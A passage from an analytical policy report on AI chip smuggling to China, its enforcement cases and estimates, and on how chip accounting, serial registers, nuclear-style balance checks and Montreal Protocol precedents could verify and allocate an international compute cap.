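| Chips through 2025 | 378 | 466 |
| H100-equivalents through 2025 | 452 | 663 |

The rows don't add up exactly because the median of a sum differs from the sum of the medians. Epoch AI's total is 23 percent higher in chips but 47 percent higher in computing power. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, such as the B200, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. Epoch AI based much of its market method on the CNAS model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

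In a later estimate for 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assumes that smugglers will take 4 percent of the chips American companies planned to make, or 276,000, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Because this figure is a scenario assumption, it isn't evidence for the other estimates. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the institute found smuggled chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the institute's total for China as 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and a fifth of that would be about 920,000.

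Estimates of the share of China's computing supply that is rented or smuggled can change because the total is uncertain too. For rented computing, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* lowered its estimate from more than a third of China's supply in April 2026 to about a fifth in November, using a new model. For smuggled chips, Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 is still the best documented, but the true number could easily be half or double that.

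### Enforcement cases

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected to Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment did not name Supermicro, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the servers went to a pass-through company that couldn't have stored or used so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

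The amount that reached China is less certain. Epoch AI reads the indictment as explicitly tracing $510 million of servers to China in April and May 2025, while FDD gives $150 million for those two months. No court has tested the allegations yet. The evidence is firmer in a much smaller case involving the company Hao Global, because a plea agreement supports the belief that 1,776 H100-class chips reached China.

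The Megaspeed case is the closest public example of a gap between records and a physical count. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia's own catalog of Megaspeed's sites listed servers holding about 86,000. The other 50,000 would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. They could be in China, but they could also be in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia hadn't cataloged.

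On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* identifies three of the seven as Singaporean, three as Malaysian and one as Thai. The seven include Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted controlled chips and that it will challenge the listing.

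Suppliers now need a license to send the seven companies anything covered by American export controls, and the department will refuse applications by default. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that the listing lacks the footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. He argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's supply, because Nvidia's processors come mostly from Taiwan. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security rejects this reading. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* supports the Bureau's position on advanced chips, because a separate rule already covers them wherever they are made, though less powerful chips may still get through.

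American authorities opened their investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and in May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The government took another 17 months to list the company and ban sales to it. A ban on new sales also doesn't show where the 50,000 chips are or correct the accounts of the country that imported them.

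Malaysian customs officers link the 30 servers they found in October 2026 to a group behind at least five attempts, including 72 servers seized in June. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the value of all five at more than $25 million, about 1 percent of the amount in the Supermicro case.

Another large flow through the region was reportedly legal. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) relays a New York Times investigation of Aivres, the American subsidiary of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion in technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, and the servers were ultimately used by Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. If the servers stayed in Southeast Asia, a territorial account would correctly record them there, while a user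 account would assign them to China. Adding them to an estimate of smuggled chips would confuse reportedly legal exports with smuggling.

### Why trade statistics mislead

Customs codes are too broad to isolate AI chips. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the international code for processors and controllers as a stand-in for AI chips and finds $304 billion of imports in 2023. That is more than double Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The code also covers the processors in phones, cars and washing machines. Servers fall under codes for data-processing machines, many of which contain no AI chips. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but the dataset behind these trade figures includes it in a group called "Other Asia" (World Trade Atlas, 2026).

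Customs figures can still show sudden changes. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to almost $1.9 billion in March 2025. Sales of ordinary computers can't plausibly explain a rise of that size, but either new Malaysian data centers or onward smuggling could.

Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can reveal possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese buyers have less reason than exporters to hide this trade, because selling these chips isn't illegal inside China. If the whole difference were smuggled servers at the Supermicro prices, it would equal about 180,000 H100s.

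Epoch AI says only that the pattern is "consistent with" smuggling, and part of the gap may come from legal trade that countries record differently. Customs offices generally record imports by country of origin, but exporters record the last destination they know. If a company assembled a server in Malaysia and sold it to China through Singapore, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded an export to Singapore.

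Company accounts cause a different error, because a company can bill a sale to one country and ship the goods to another. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion of sales to Singapore, 18 percent of its revenue, but shipped less than 2 percent there, according to Voronoi's *Nvidia Sales Revenue by Geographic Distribution (2010–2024)*. Singapore's second trade minister put the share shipped there at less than 1 percent, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025). Counting the billed sales as imports would overstate Singapore's imports of Nvidia products at least ninefold.

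The share of Nvidia's sales billed to Singapore reached 22 percent in one quarter of 2025. Nvidia, quoted by Wccftech, says that customers use Singapore to centralize invoices and that its products are "almost always shipped elsewhere". Large sales to Singapore are therefore poor evidence of smuggling, but they don't rule it out, because the invoices don't show where the chips ended up.

Nvidia has since begun reporting sales by the location of the customer's headquarters, which removes the Singapore problem but creates another. Many of its direct customers are Taiwanese companies that build servers for someone else. Nvidia's *Segment Information* estimates that 76 percent of its data-center revenue from these customers in fiscal 2026 was attributable to final customers in the United States and Europe, but counting by headquarters assigns those sales to Taiwan. None of these figures can replace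 delivery records that list the model, quantity and delivery address of the chips in each shipment.

### How a small leak breaks a cap

Diversion that looks minor to the countries losing chips can put the country receiving them far over its cap. Suppose, with invented figures, that a capped country may hold 1 million H100-equivalents and already does. Other countries import 10 million, and smugglers divert 2 percent of those imports to the capped country:

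10 million × 2% = 200,000

The capped country then has 1.2 million, which is 20 percent over its limit. In general, for a country that has filled its cap:

excess as a share of the cap = diversion rate × other countries' imports ÷ cap

The next table applies the formula to other invented cases, all with a cap of 1 million.

| Other countries' imports | 0.5% diverted | 2% diverted | 4% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
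| 5 million | 2.5% over | 10% over | 20% over |
| 10 million | 5% over | 20% over | 40% over |
| 20 million | 10% over | 40% over | 80% over |

If one country is capped at 1 million chips and other countries import 10 million, the exporting and importing countries would have to limit diversion to 0.5 percent of those imports to keep the capped country within 5 percent of its cap. If imports doubled and the cap stayed the same, they would have to limit diversion to 0.25 percent. An agreement that tightly caps one country and lets other countries' imports grow every year therefore needs better enforcement every year.

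The excess also accumulates, because chips last for several years. If smugglers divert 2 percent of 10 million imported chips each year for three years, and none of the chips wear out, the country ends up 60 percent over its cap.

The 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate are about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. Inspectors in the importing countries would have to notice a loss of a few percent, which could easily be within the error of their inventories. Inspectors in the capped country would be looking for a much larger share of the local stock, but its government may not let them in.

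The formula gives the worst case, in which the country has already used its full allowance. A country with 700,000 lawful H100-equivalents could receive 200,000 more without exceeding 1 million, though it would still have broken the import rules.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, estimates how tighter enforcement would affect the gap between American and Chinese computing power. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad.

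| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington lets Chinese companies rent through large American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Washington enforces controls strictly | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The strict scenario combines action against smuggling, controls on rented computing and an end to H200 licenses. Rhodium Group estimates that they would widen the 2027 gap between American computing power and what Chinese companies can use from 6 times to 12 times. If American computing power stayed the same, Chinese companies would have half as much to use. The estimate doesn't show how much of the change would come from stopping smuggling.

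The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips provide a fifth of China's computing and rented computing provides nearly a quarter. If these shares are right, removing all the smuggled chips would widen a sixfold gap to 7.5 times, and removing the rented computing as well would widen it to about 11 times. These rough figures overstate what enforcement could do in a year, because border controls can't remove smuggled chips already running in China. They also combine two organizations' models, which may count different chips.

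The ratios also mix two ways of counting. The American figure covers chips in the United States, whoever uses them, and the Chinese figure covers chips available to Chinese companies, wherever they are. If a Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s in Virginia, both figures could include those chips. This double counting matters most in the scenario where American cloud companies rent chips to Chinese companies.

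By 2030, China's domestic chip production affects the gap more than enforcement does. Under strict controls, the gap ranges from 5 to 17 times, depending on how quickly China expands that production. Strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth gives the same gap as the looser policy with slow growth. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy between the two scenarios. It considers action against smuggling and unregulated renting necessary for either scenario to be coherent.

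### Licenses, liability and inspections

The November 2026 license requirement for four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil lets American officials examine many orders before the chips leave. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, McGuire argues that the choice of countries makes sense because Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia import far more AI chips than the size of their economies would suggest. Large imports can also mean large data centers, so they are a reason to check a shipment but don't prove that someone will divert it.

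Smugglers can also route chips through countries that aren't on the list. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million. The shipments went through Malaysia, Vietnam and India, and the new requirement doesn't cover Vietnam or India. The government could add both countries, but each addition would mean more paperwork for honest buyers and more applications to review.

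ChinaTalk reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security expects about 100 more license applications a year under the November rule. The bureau's staff could probably read that many, but a license review can't detect a well-prepared false customer, and it ends before the chips arrive.

Exporter liability gives companies a reason to check further, and a chipmaker often knows more than any customs office. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks, according to The Rakyat Post. A government can't keep a reliable count of the chips on its territory if it has to ask a foreign company who owns them.

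American law generally requires an exporter to have "knowledge" of a prohibited use before these controls apply. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such use (National Law Review, 2026). A company that ignores obvious warnings can be liable, but one deceived by a customer may not be. Gigabyte had its permits and a contract prohibiting resale, but it could only ask its customer for an explanation and threaten to stop deliveries.

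The Institute for Progress argued in 2025 that American chip companies profit indirectly from smuggling and have little incentive to prevent it. Nvidia replies that it doesn't support diversion and sells to well-known partners. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed long before the government acted, which supports that defense, but Megaspeed had already bought many chips by then. A stricter rule could fine sellers for any chip they can't account for, even if they didn't know of any smuggling. Sellers would then watch their customers more closely, but they might also refuse small buyers in risky countries, including honest ones.

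In an end-use check, an inspector visits to see whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be. Of these remedies, only end-use checks can reveal that chips were removed after installation, but a single visit isn't enough. Epoch AI's list of diverted chips includes a $120 million order large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly used dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Inspectors therefore have to confirm the identity of working chips and return with little warning.

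On-site checks for diverted chips need many inspectors. In a hypothetical region with 1,000 sites, where one team can check a site in a week, five teams working 50 weeks a year would need four years to visit every site once. By then, many of the chips would be near the end of their lives. Inspectors could start with the largest sites, the newest chips and buyers with no history, and use remote location checks to help choose which sites to visit.

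Inspectors also need the host country's consent. Fortune (2025) reported that Washington asked Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia introduced permits for exports and transshipment later that year, and the 2026 seizures suggest the permits had some effect. But The Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it still lacks specific laws against physical re-export, which is hard to reconcile with the Associated Press's account of the permits. Until Malaysia clarifies what its law covers, a foreign inspector who finds an empty rack there may not know whether local police can pursue the owner.

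## Reconciling the accounts

To reconcile the accounts, officials compare records that different people made of the same chips and try to explain every difference. They start with paper records, because comparing them takes little effort, and then visit sites to investigate the differences that remain. An empty rack suggests diversion only if the accounts show that it should hold chips.

### Four comparisons

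Officials begin by matching each exporter's record with the importer's. In a hypothetical case, one member reports sending 400,000 chips to another, which reports receiving 385,000. Shipping dates show that 11,000 were still in transit on December 31, and a search of customs entries finds 2,500 more under the wrong code. That leaves 1,500 chips to trace. Matching can't reveal a shipment that neither country recorded, or one that both recorded under the same false description.

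The Montreal Protocol's members already compare trade records, with modest results. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/12* lists innocent causes of mismatches, such as year-end shipments and incomplete data, alongside illegal trade. On the treaty's forms, exporters are asked for the destination of their shipments, but importers can choose whether to name the source. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), countries named the destination for 99 percent of exports by weight in 2024, but the source for only 72 percent of imports. An exporting country sees the imports attributed to it only if it asks, and just 25 of the 71 countries that importers named had asked.

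World exports and imports should be nearly equal. In 2024 the members reported exports of 642,927 tonnes and imports of 607,251, a difference of 5.5 percent. In 2019 their reported imports were 80 percent higher than their exports. The Secretariat does not explain why, but countries may have started reporting hydrofluorocarbons at different times. A chip agreement should require exporting and importing countries to name each other in their reports, and its staff should send every mismatch to both governments without waiting for a request.

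Next, officials compare each factory's declared output with the memory and packaging it used. This can reveal unreported chips if there are more of them than error in the yield estimate could explain.

Officials then compare the number of chips registered at each site with the site's power use. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 5 megawatts. If it draws only 2 megawatts, some of the chips may be idle or gone. But an operator who had sold 3,000 of them could hide the sale by running ordinary servers that draw the other 3 megawatts, so power readings mainly help inspectors choose which sites to visit.

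The last step is to calculate the balance gap, the difference between the chips that should exist and the chips that inspectors find.

| Comparison | False entries it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter's record with importer's | Shipments that only one side recorded, or that the two sides recorded differently | Shipments that both sides omitted or misdescribed, and shipments to non-members |
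| Factory output with memory and packaging | Large unreported production | Production smaller than the error in the yield, and chips made from hidden stores of parts |
| Registered chips with power use and inspection | Chips missing from a declared site, or present but unregistered | Chips at undeclared sites |
| Expected stock with counted stock | Unrecorded losses anywhere in the system | Losses smaller than the measurement error, and chips missing from both figures |

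When a gap appears, officials should rule out the ordinary explanations first: shipments in transit, chips in repair shops, and chip models entered with the wrong score. If the gap remains after a fixed period, the agreement could keep counting the missing chips against the cap of the last country that recorded them. That country would then have a reason to find them, and it couldn't report chips as lost to make room for imported replacements.

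### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with balance gaps for decades. They call the gap material unaccounted for (MUF). The US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives a formula that amounts to:

MUF = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory found by measurement

The part in parentheses is the amount that should be there according to the books. In a chip account, it corresponds to the closing stock on paper.

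A gap in the accounts means different things depending on whether a nuclear facility handles separate items or bulk material. A storage pond holds sealed fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count. The count should match the books exactly, so even one missing assembly means something has gone wrong, if only a clerical mistake. A plant that dissolves spent fuel handles liquids and powders, which staff must weigh and sample, and some of the material sticks to pipes and filters. A gap is normal there, and inspectors have to judge whether it is larger than measurement error could explain.

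The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* describes plants that handle plutonium in bulk as a particular challenge. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, the error could be up to 80 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so ten bombs' worth could disappear within that error.

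One remedy is to keep many small accounts. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* covers accounts for the state, for each facility, and for each "material balance area", a zone with its own inventory. Parties to a chip agreement could likewise keep a separate balance for each factory, warehouse and data center. A loss of 5,000 chips would be obvious in a warehouse that should hold 20,000, but not in a national total of several million.

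### What a gap of 450,000 chips proves

Without serial numbers, chip accounts have the same weakness as accounts of bulk material, because officials estimate the totals. Suppose factories have made 10 million chips since an agreement began, none have been retired, and every country is a member. Inspectors know output to within 1 percent and the installed stock to within 2 percent, where each percentage is one standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate tends to miss. The errors are 100,000 and about 200,000 chips. If they are independent, they combine as follows:

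standard error of the gap = √(100,000² + 200,000²) ≈ 224,000

Even if everyone reported honestly, the accounts would still differ by more than about 450,000 chips (two standard errors) roughly one time in 20 by chance. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence of false reporting. Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is close to that threshold, at 466,000.

A small gap doesn't rule out theft. If smugglers took 450,000 chips and officials investigated only gaps above 450,000, the theft would have an even chance of escaping notice, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the gap as to enlarge it. With that threshold, a theft would have to reach about 815,000 chips for officials to be 95 percent sure of detecting it.

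Improving the less accurate measurement helps most. Halving the error in the installed stock would cut the combined error from 224,000 to 141,000, while halving the error in output would cut it only to 206,000.

The error in the total also depends on whether the same mistake repeats each year. Suppose the 10 million chips came from five years of output at 2 million a year, with an error of 20,000 in each year's figure. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the error in the total would be only about 45,000. If officials used the same wrong yield every year, the errors would add up to 100,000, and longer records wouldn't correct them. Officials could also understate the gap if they estimated the installed stock from the makers' sales records, because a chip missing from those records would be missing from both sides of the balance.

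### How serial numbers change the count

Serial numbers let officials check chips one by one. The factory enters each number in a register when the chip passes its final test. From then on, the number should appear at a declared site, in a recorded shipment or on a verified certificate of destruction. For example, if a register lists 10 million chips and officials match 9.7 million to data centers, 100,000 to warehouses and shipments, and 180,000 to certificates, 20,000 chips remain unaccounted for.

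An error of 224,000 chips would be large enough to explain a gap of 20,000. But officials now have a list of the missing chips and the last holder of each. If 14,000 of them went to the same distributor, officials can start with that distributor.

Inspectors still have to check that the chips on the list exist, but a fairly small sample is enough. If they pick 5,000 serial numbers at random from the 10 million and find every chip, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 6,000 of the 10 million are missing. They must be free to visit any site where a sampled chip is supposed to be, and must arrive before the owner can borrow chips from another site.

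Even if every registered chip is where it should be, the register can't reveal chips that the factory never entered, because they have no registered number to check. Only the comparison with wafers, memory and packaging could reveal them, and that comparison is subject to the yield error. If 3 percent of the output bypassed the register, 300,000 chips would be missing from the accounts.

False retirements don't create a discrepancy in the accounts either. If 5 percent of the 180,000 certificates were false, 9,000 chips would have been removed from the accounts without being destroyed. Even if inspectors witness the destruction, an owner might submit a cheaper chip under the serial number of an expensive one.

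Smugglers can also alter a chip's identity. They might engrave a working chip's registered number on a dead chip, leave the dead chip in the server and sell the working one. The register would show a duplicate if the working chip later appeared at another declared site, but not if it went to a non-member country. A printed number is therefore weaker evidence than a reply signed with a secret key inside the chip, and both are weaker than a signed reply that an inspector obtains while standing next to the server.

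### Illegal CFCs and the licensing system

The ozone accounts show how wrong self-reported figures can be. The European Union banned most CFC production in 1995 and the United States in 1996, but other countries could still make CFCs, and smuggling soon followed. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found that most of the illegal CFCs reaching the United States came from Russia through European brokers. Most of them traveled as goods in transit, which countries don't record as imports under the treaty's rules.

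Estimates of the illegal trade in ozone-depleting substances vary as widely as those for chips. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unfinished Business* gives 20,000 tonnes a year for the mid-1990s. The industry group EFCTC's *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs* gives up to 38,000 tonnes, or about a fifth of legal trade.

The Dehon Group, which had about a third of the European CFC business, provided the basis for an estimate of total European sales. Subtracting the legal supply (permitted production, stockpiles and recycling) from that estimate left an unexplained gap of about 8,000 tonnes in 1995 and 6,500 in 1996, according to Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes*. The method is sensible, but any error in Dehon's market share changes the size of the gap. If its true share had been 30 percent instead of 33, total sales would have been 10 percent higher and the gap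 would have grown by the same number of tonnes.

A simpler comparison, between import permits and trade statistics, also worked. In one year of the 1990s, the European Commission allowed Britain to import 500 tonnes of CFCs from Russia, but The Independent reported that trade statistics already showed 3,800 tonnes for the first six months.

The treaty's members agreed in 1997 to require licenses for imports and exports, including used and recycled material. By 2003, 116 countries had licensing systems, according to figures in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/20*. A license adds a record made before the shipment leaves. Governments can also consult each other in advance through a voluntary scheme, which 112 countries and the European Union use, according to UNEP OzonAction.

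The results are hard to judge. EFCTC cites a United Nations estimate that smugglers were still bringing up to 14,000 tonnes of CFCs a year into developing countries in 2006. That is less than in the 1990s, but legal trade had shrunk too. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) puts illegal trade in 2005 at 10 to 20 percent of legal trade, which is not clearly below the earlier share.

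Many of the licensing systems are also incomplete. In a 2025 review of 100 of them, summarized in the same briefing, only 70 explicitly required a license for exports, about a quarter covered transit, and 29 issued a license for each shipment. Members have to report that they have a system, but nobody checks whether it works. For chips, a license should cover a single shipment and list its serial numbers, so that customs officers can close the entry when the same chips arrive.

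No one checked the yearly returns closely either. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, found that the treaty's compliance committee had spent nearly all its data work chasing missing reports and had paid little attention to whether the reports it received were accurate.

Corrections still depend heavily on trust. The Secretariat's 2026 document lists eight countries whose reported consumption for 2024 had exceeded a limit. Five of them sent in new figures, all of which were within the limits. Eritrea, whose limit for hydrofluorocarbons was 169,249 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, corrected its figure from 169,266 to 169,245. Uganda cut its figure from 94,318 to 35,728, below its limit of 39,432. The corrections may all be honest, but no one can tell from the returns alone.

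### How the atmosphere exposed unreported CFC-11

Licensing couldn't help with gas that a factory made and sold inside one country without telling anyone. Scientists discovered that problem by measuring the air. CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for decades and breaks down at a known rate, so they can calculate emissions without using any country's report:

emissions = change in the amount in the atmosphere + amount destroyed there

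Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006. Old foams and equipment still leaked the gas, but the leaks should have shrunk every year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the atmospheric concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. By their simplest model, emissions had risen from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000.

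That increase is about 2.6 times its error, which is suggestive but not overwhelming. The calculation also assumed that air circulation hadn't changed, and when Montzka and colleagues simulated the actual weather, they found that the increase might be as little as half that size. Other evidence strengthened the case. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50 percent, and none of the simulations with constant emissions reproduced this. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with industrial gases from eastern Asia, which it hadn't done before 2013.

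Montzka and colleagues also considered whether the gas could have come from old products. For that to be true, the share of the remaining CFC-11 that leaked each year would have had to double in 15 years, which they thought unlikely. They concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

Locating the emissions required instruments closer to the source. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They combined these with computer models of how weather carries pollution, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains. According to Nature Asia, eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mainly from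 around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

That was about half of the global increase. The monitoring stations didn't cover the whole world closely enough to locate the rest. In 2018, investigators on the ground from the Environmental Investigation Agency also found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam makers, as the group recounts in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. China stepped up its inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

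The check was effective but slow. Emissions rose after 2012, and the first paper appeared in May 2018. A similar delay would be serious for chips, because a hidden cluster could do most of its useful work in six years.

Air measurements can also expose false claims that a chemical was destroyed, which are similar to false claims that chips were retired. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty's members have promised to destroy as far as possible. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* estimates emissions of 14,000 tonnes in 2023, five times what countries had reported in 2021, and concludes that countries have destroyed less than they reported.

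### What could replace the atmosphere

CFC-11 from any factory ends up in the same air, whether or not the government reports it, but chips leave no such shared trace. Electricity use is the nearest substitute, though it would work much less well at a national scale. If 450,000 hidden chips used a kilowatt each, including cooling, they would draw 450 megawatts. This would be less than one part in 2,000 of the demand in a large country that used 1,000 gigawatts on average, well within ordinary variation. A single 450-megawatt site would be conspicuous, but fifty sites of 9 megawatts each would usually be too small for satellites to identify as data centers.

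*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, separates what a state can learn alone from what it can learn with the other side's help. Satellites and intelligence can give a general picture of another country's investment in computing and power, but they can't reliably show what its computers are doing. Harack and colleagues therefore consider them of limited use for checking rules on computation. They expect more from cooperation, and judge that governments can't yet verify rules for data centers but could after about five years of serious work.

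*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends tracking chips rather than hoping to detect secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow, hidden sites are hard to find, and developers may learn to train one model across many smaller sites. Harack and colleagues assume for this last reason that inspectors must cover small data centers as well as large ones. Aaron Scher is an author of both reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were fully independent.

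Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. They are more doubtful about using power readings to identify what a chip is doing, because a determined state could disguise the work. They suggest "compute accounting" instead, in which a data center shows how it used its chips and inspectors verify as much of the record as they can. The chip use that inspectors can't verify is a balance gap, measured in chip-hours.

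Even a small share of unverified chip-hours can matter. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors verified 99 percent of them, 72,000 would remain unverified. Running at half their 16-bit peak, the chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^23 operations in that time. This is below the 10^24 limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues but 13 times the level at which a training run would need approval.

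Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, including for checking claims about chip production. Like atmospheric measurements, whistleblower reports don't depend on the government's figures. Suppose a hidden operation employs 500 people, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 92 percent. If fear of punishment cut each person's chance to 0.05 percent, the overall chance would fall to 22 percent. The method would therefore work worst in the countries most willing to hide chips.

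Inspectors could also do the equivalent of air sampling by checking chips that turn up outside declared sites. TechInsights did something similar when it took apart a Huawei processor and found a die from TSMC. Inspectors could buy chips from resellers and repair shops and look up their serial numbers. If 10 out of 200 had no entry in a register of 10 million, and the sample was representative, about 530,000 chips would be missing from the register. Allowing for sampling error, the number could be from about 250,000 to 1 million. But resellers' stock isn't a random sample of the world's chips, and chips in a government's secret cluster may never reach a reseller or repair shop.

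## Setting the level and dividing it among countries

Negotiators usually want to limit a stock of computing power, but factories and customs offices need a yearly number. To convert the stock limit into a yearly number, an agreement has to account for chips that wear out and chips that inspectors never find.

### From a tolerable stock to a yearly quota

The calculation starts with a ceiling, the largest stock that the members will tolerate at some future date. Subtracting a margin for undetected chips gives the permitted declared stock. Then:

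production over the period = permitted declared stock − opening declared stock + expected retirements

In an invented case, the members declare 20 million H100-equivalents at the start and will tolerate 30 million after five years. They expect to retire 2 million a year, or 10 million in all. Owners may have left up to 1 million out of their opening declarations. Factories may turn out 100,000 a year that never enter the accounts, which adds 500,000 over five years. If 5 percent of the retirements are false, another 500,000 are still working. The margin is therefore 2 million, and the permitted declared stock is 28 million:

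28 − 20 + 10 = 18 million over five years, or 3.6 million a year

Without the margin, the quota would be 4 million a year. The world margin doesn't need to cover smuggling, because a smuggled chip was already counted as production when it passed its final test.

A lower ceiling makes the same margin more costly, as the next table shows in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Ceiling after five years | Permitted declared stock | Production over five years | Yearly quota |
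|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28 | 18 | 3.6 |
| 25 | 23 | 13 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 18 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With a ceiling below 12 million, members would have to scrap working chips even if the factories made none.

The margin above adds up three worst cases, which is the safer choice because a government that wanted to cheat could use all three openings at once. Combining them as independent errors would suit honest mistakes and give √(1² + 0.5² + 0.5²), or about 1.2 million. The right margin also depends on how good the inspections are. Plan A, a deal between the United States and China proposed by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies on tracking 98.5 percent of chips, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). If 1.5 percent of a stock of 30 million escaped, the margin would be only 450,000.

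The ceiling is the least certain number. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they set their training limits low and let the members change them. A fixed ceiling also needs a schedule of reviews or cuts, because better algorithms make it possible to train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

A country's import quota comes from the same calculation, minus what its own factories make:

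net imports = permitted declared stock − opening declared stock + expected retirements − production

This margin should allow for smuggling. Suppose a country without chip factories declares 1 million chips, has a ceiling of 1.5 million and will retire 500,000 over five years. If smugglers might bring in 200,000, its declared stock can rise only to 1.3 million, so it can import 800,000 over the five years, or 160,000 a year.

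### Ways to divide it

The next table divides the 3.6 million among four invented countries. The leader has 70 percent of the existing chips and 350 million people; its rival has 15 percent and 1.4 billion; the populous importer has 5 percent and 1.4 billion; and the small rich importer has 10 percent and 50 million. The table's figures are in thousands of H100-equivalents a year.

| Rule | Leader | Rival | Populous importer | Small rich importer |
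|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past shares | 2,520 | 540 | 180 | 360 |
| Population | 394 | 1,575 | 1,575 | 56 |
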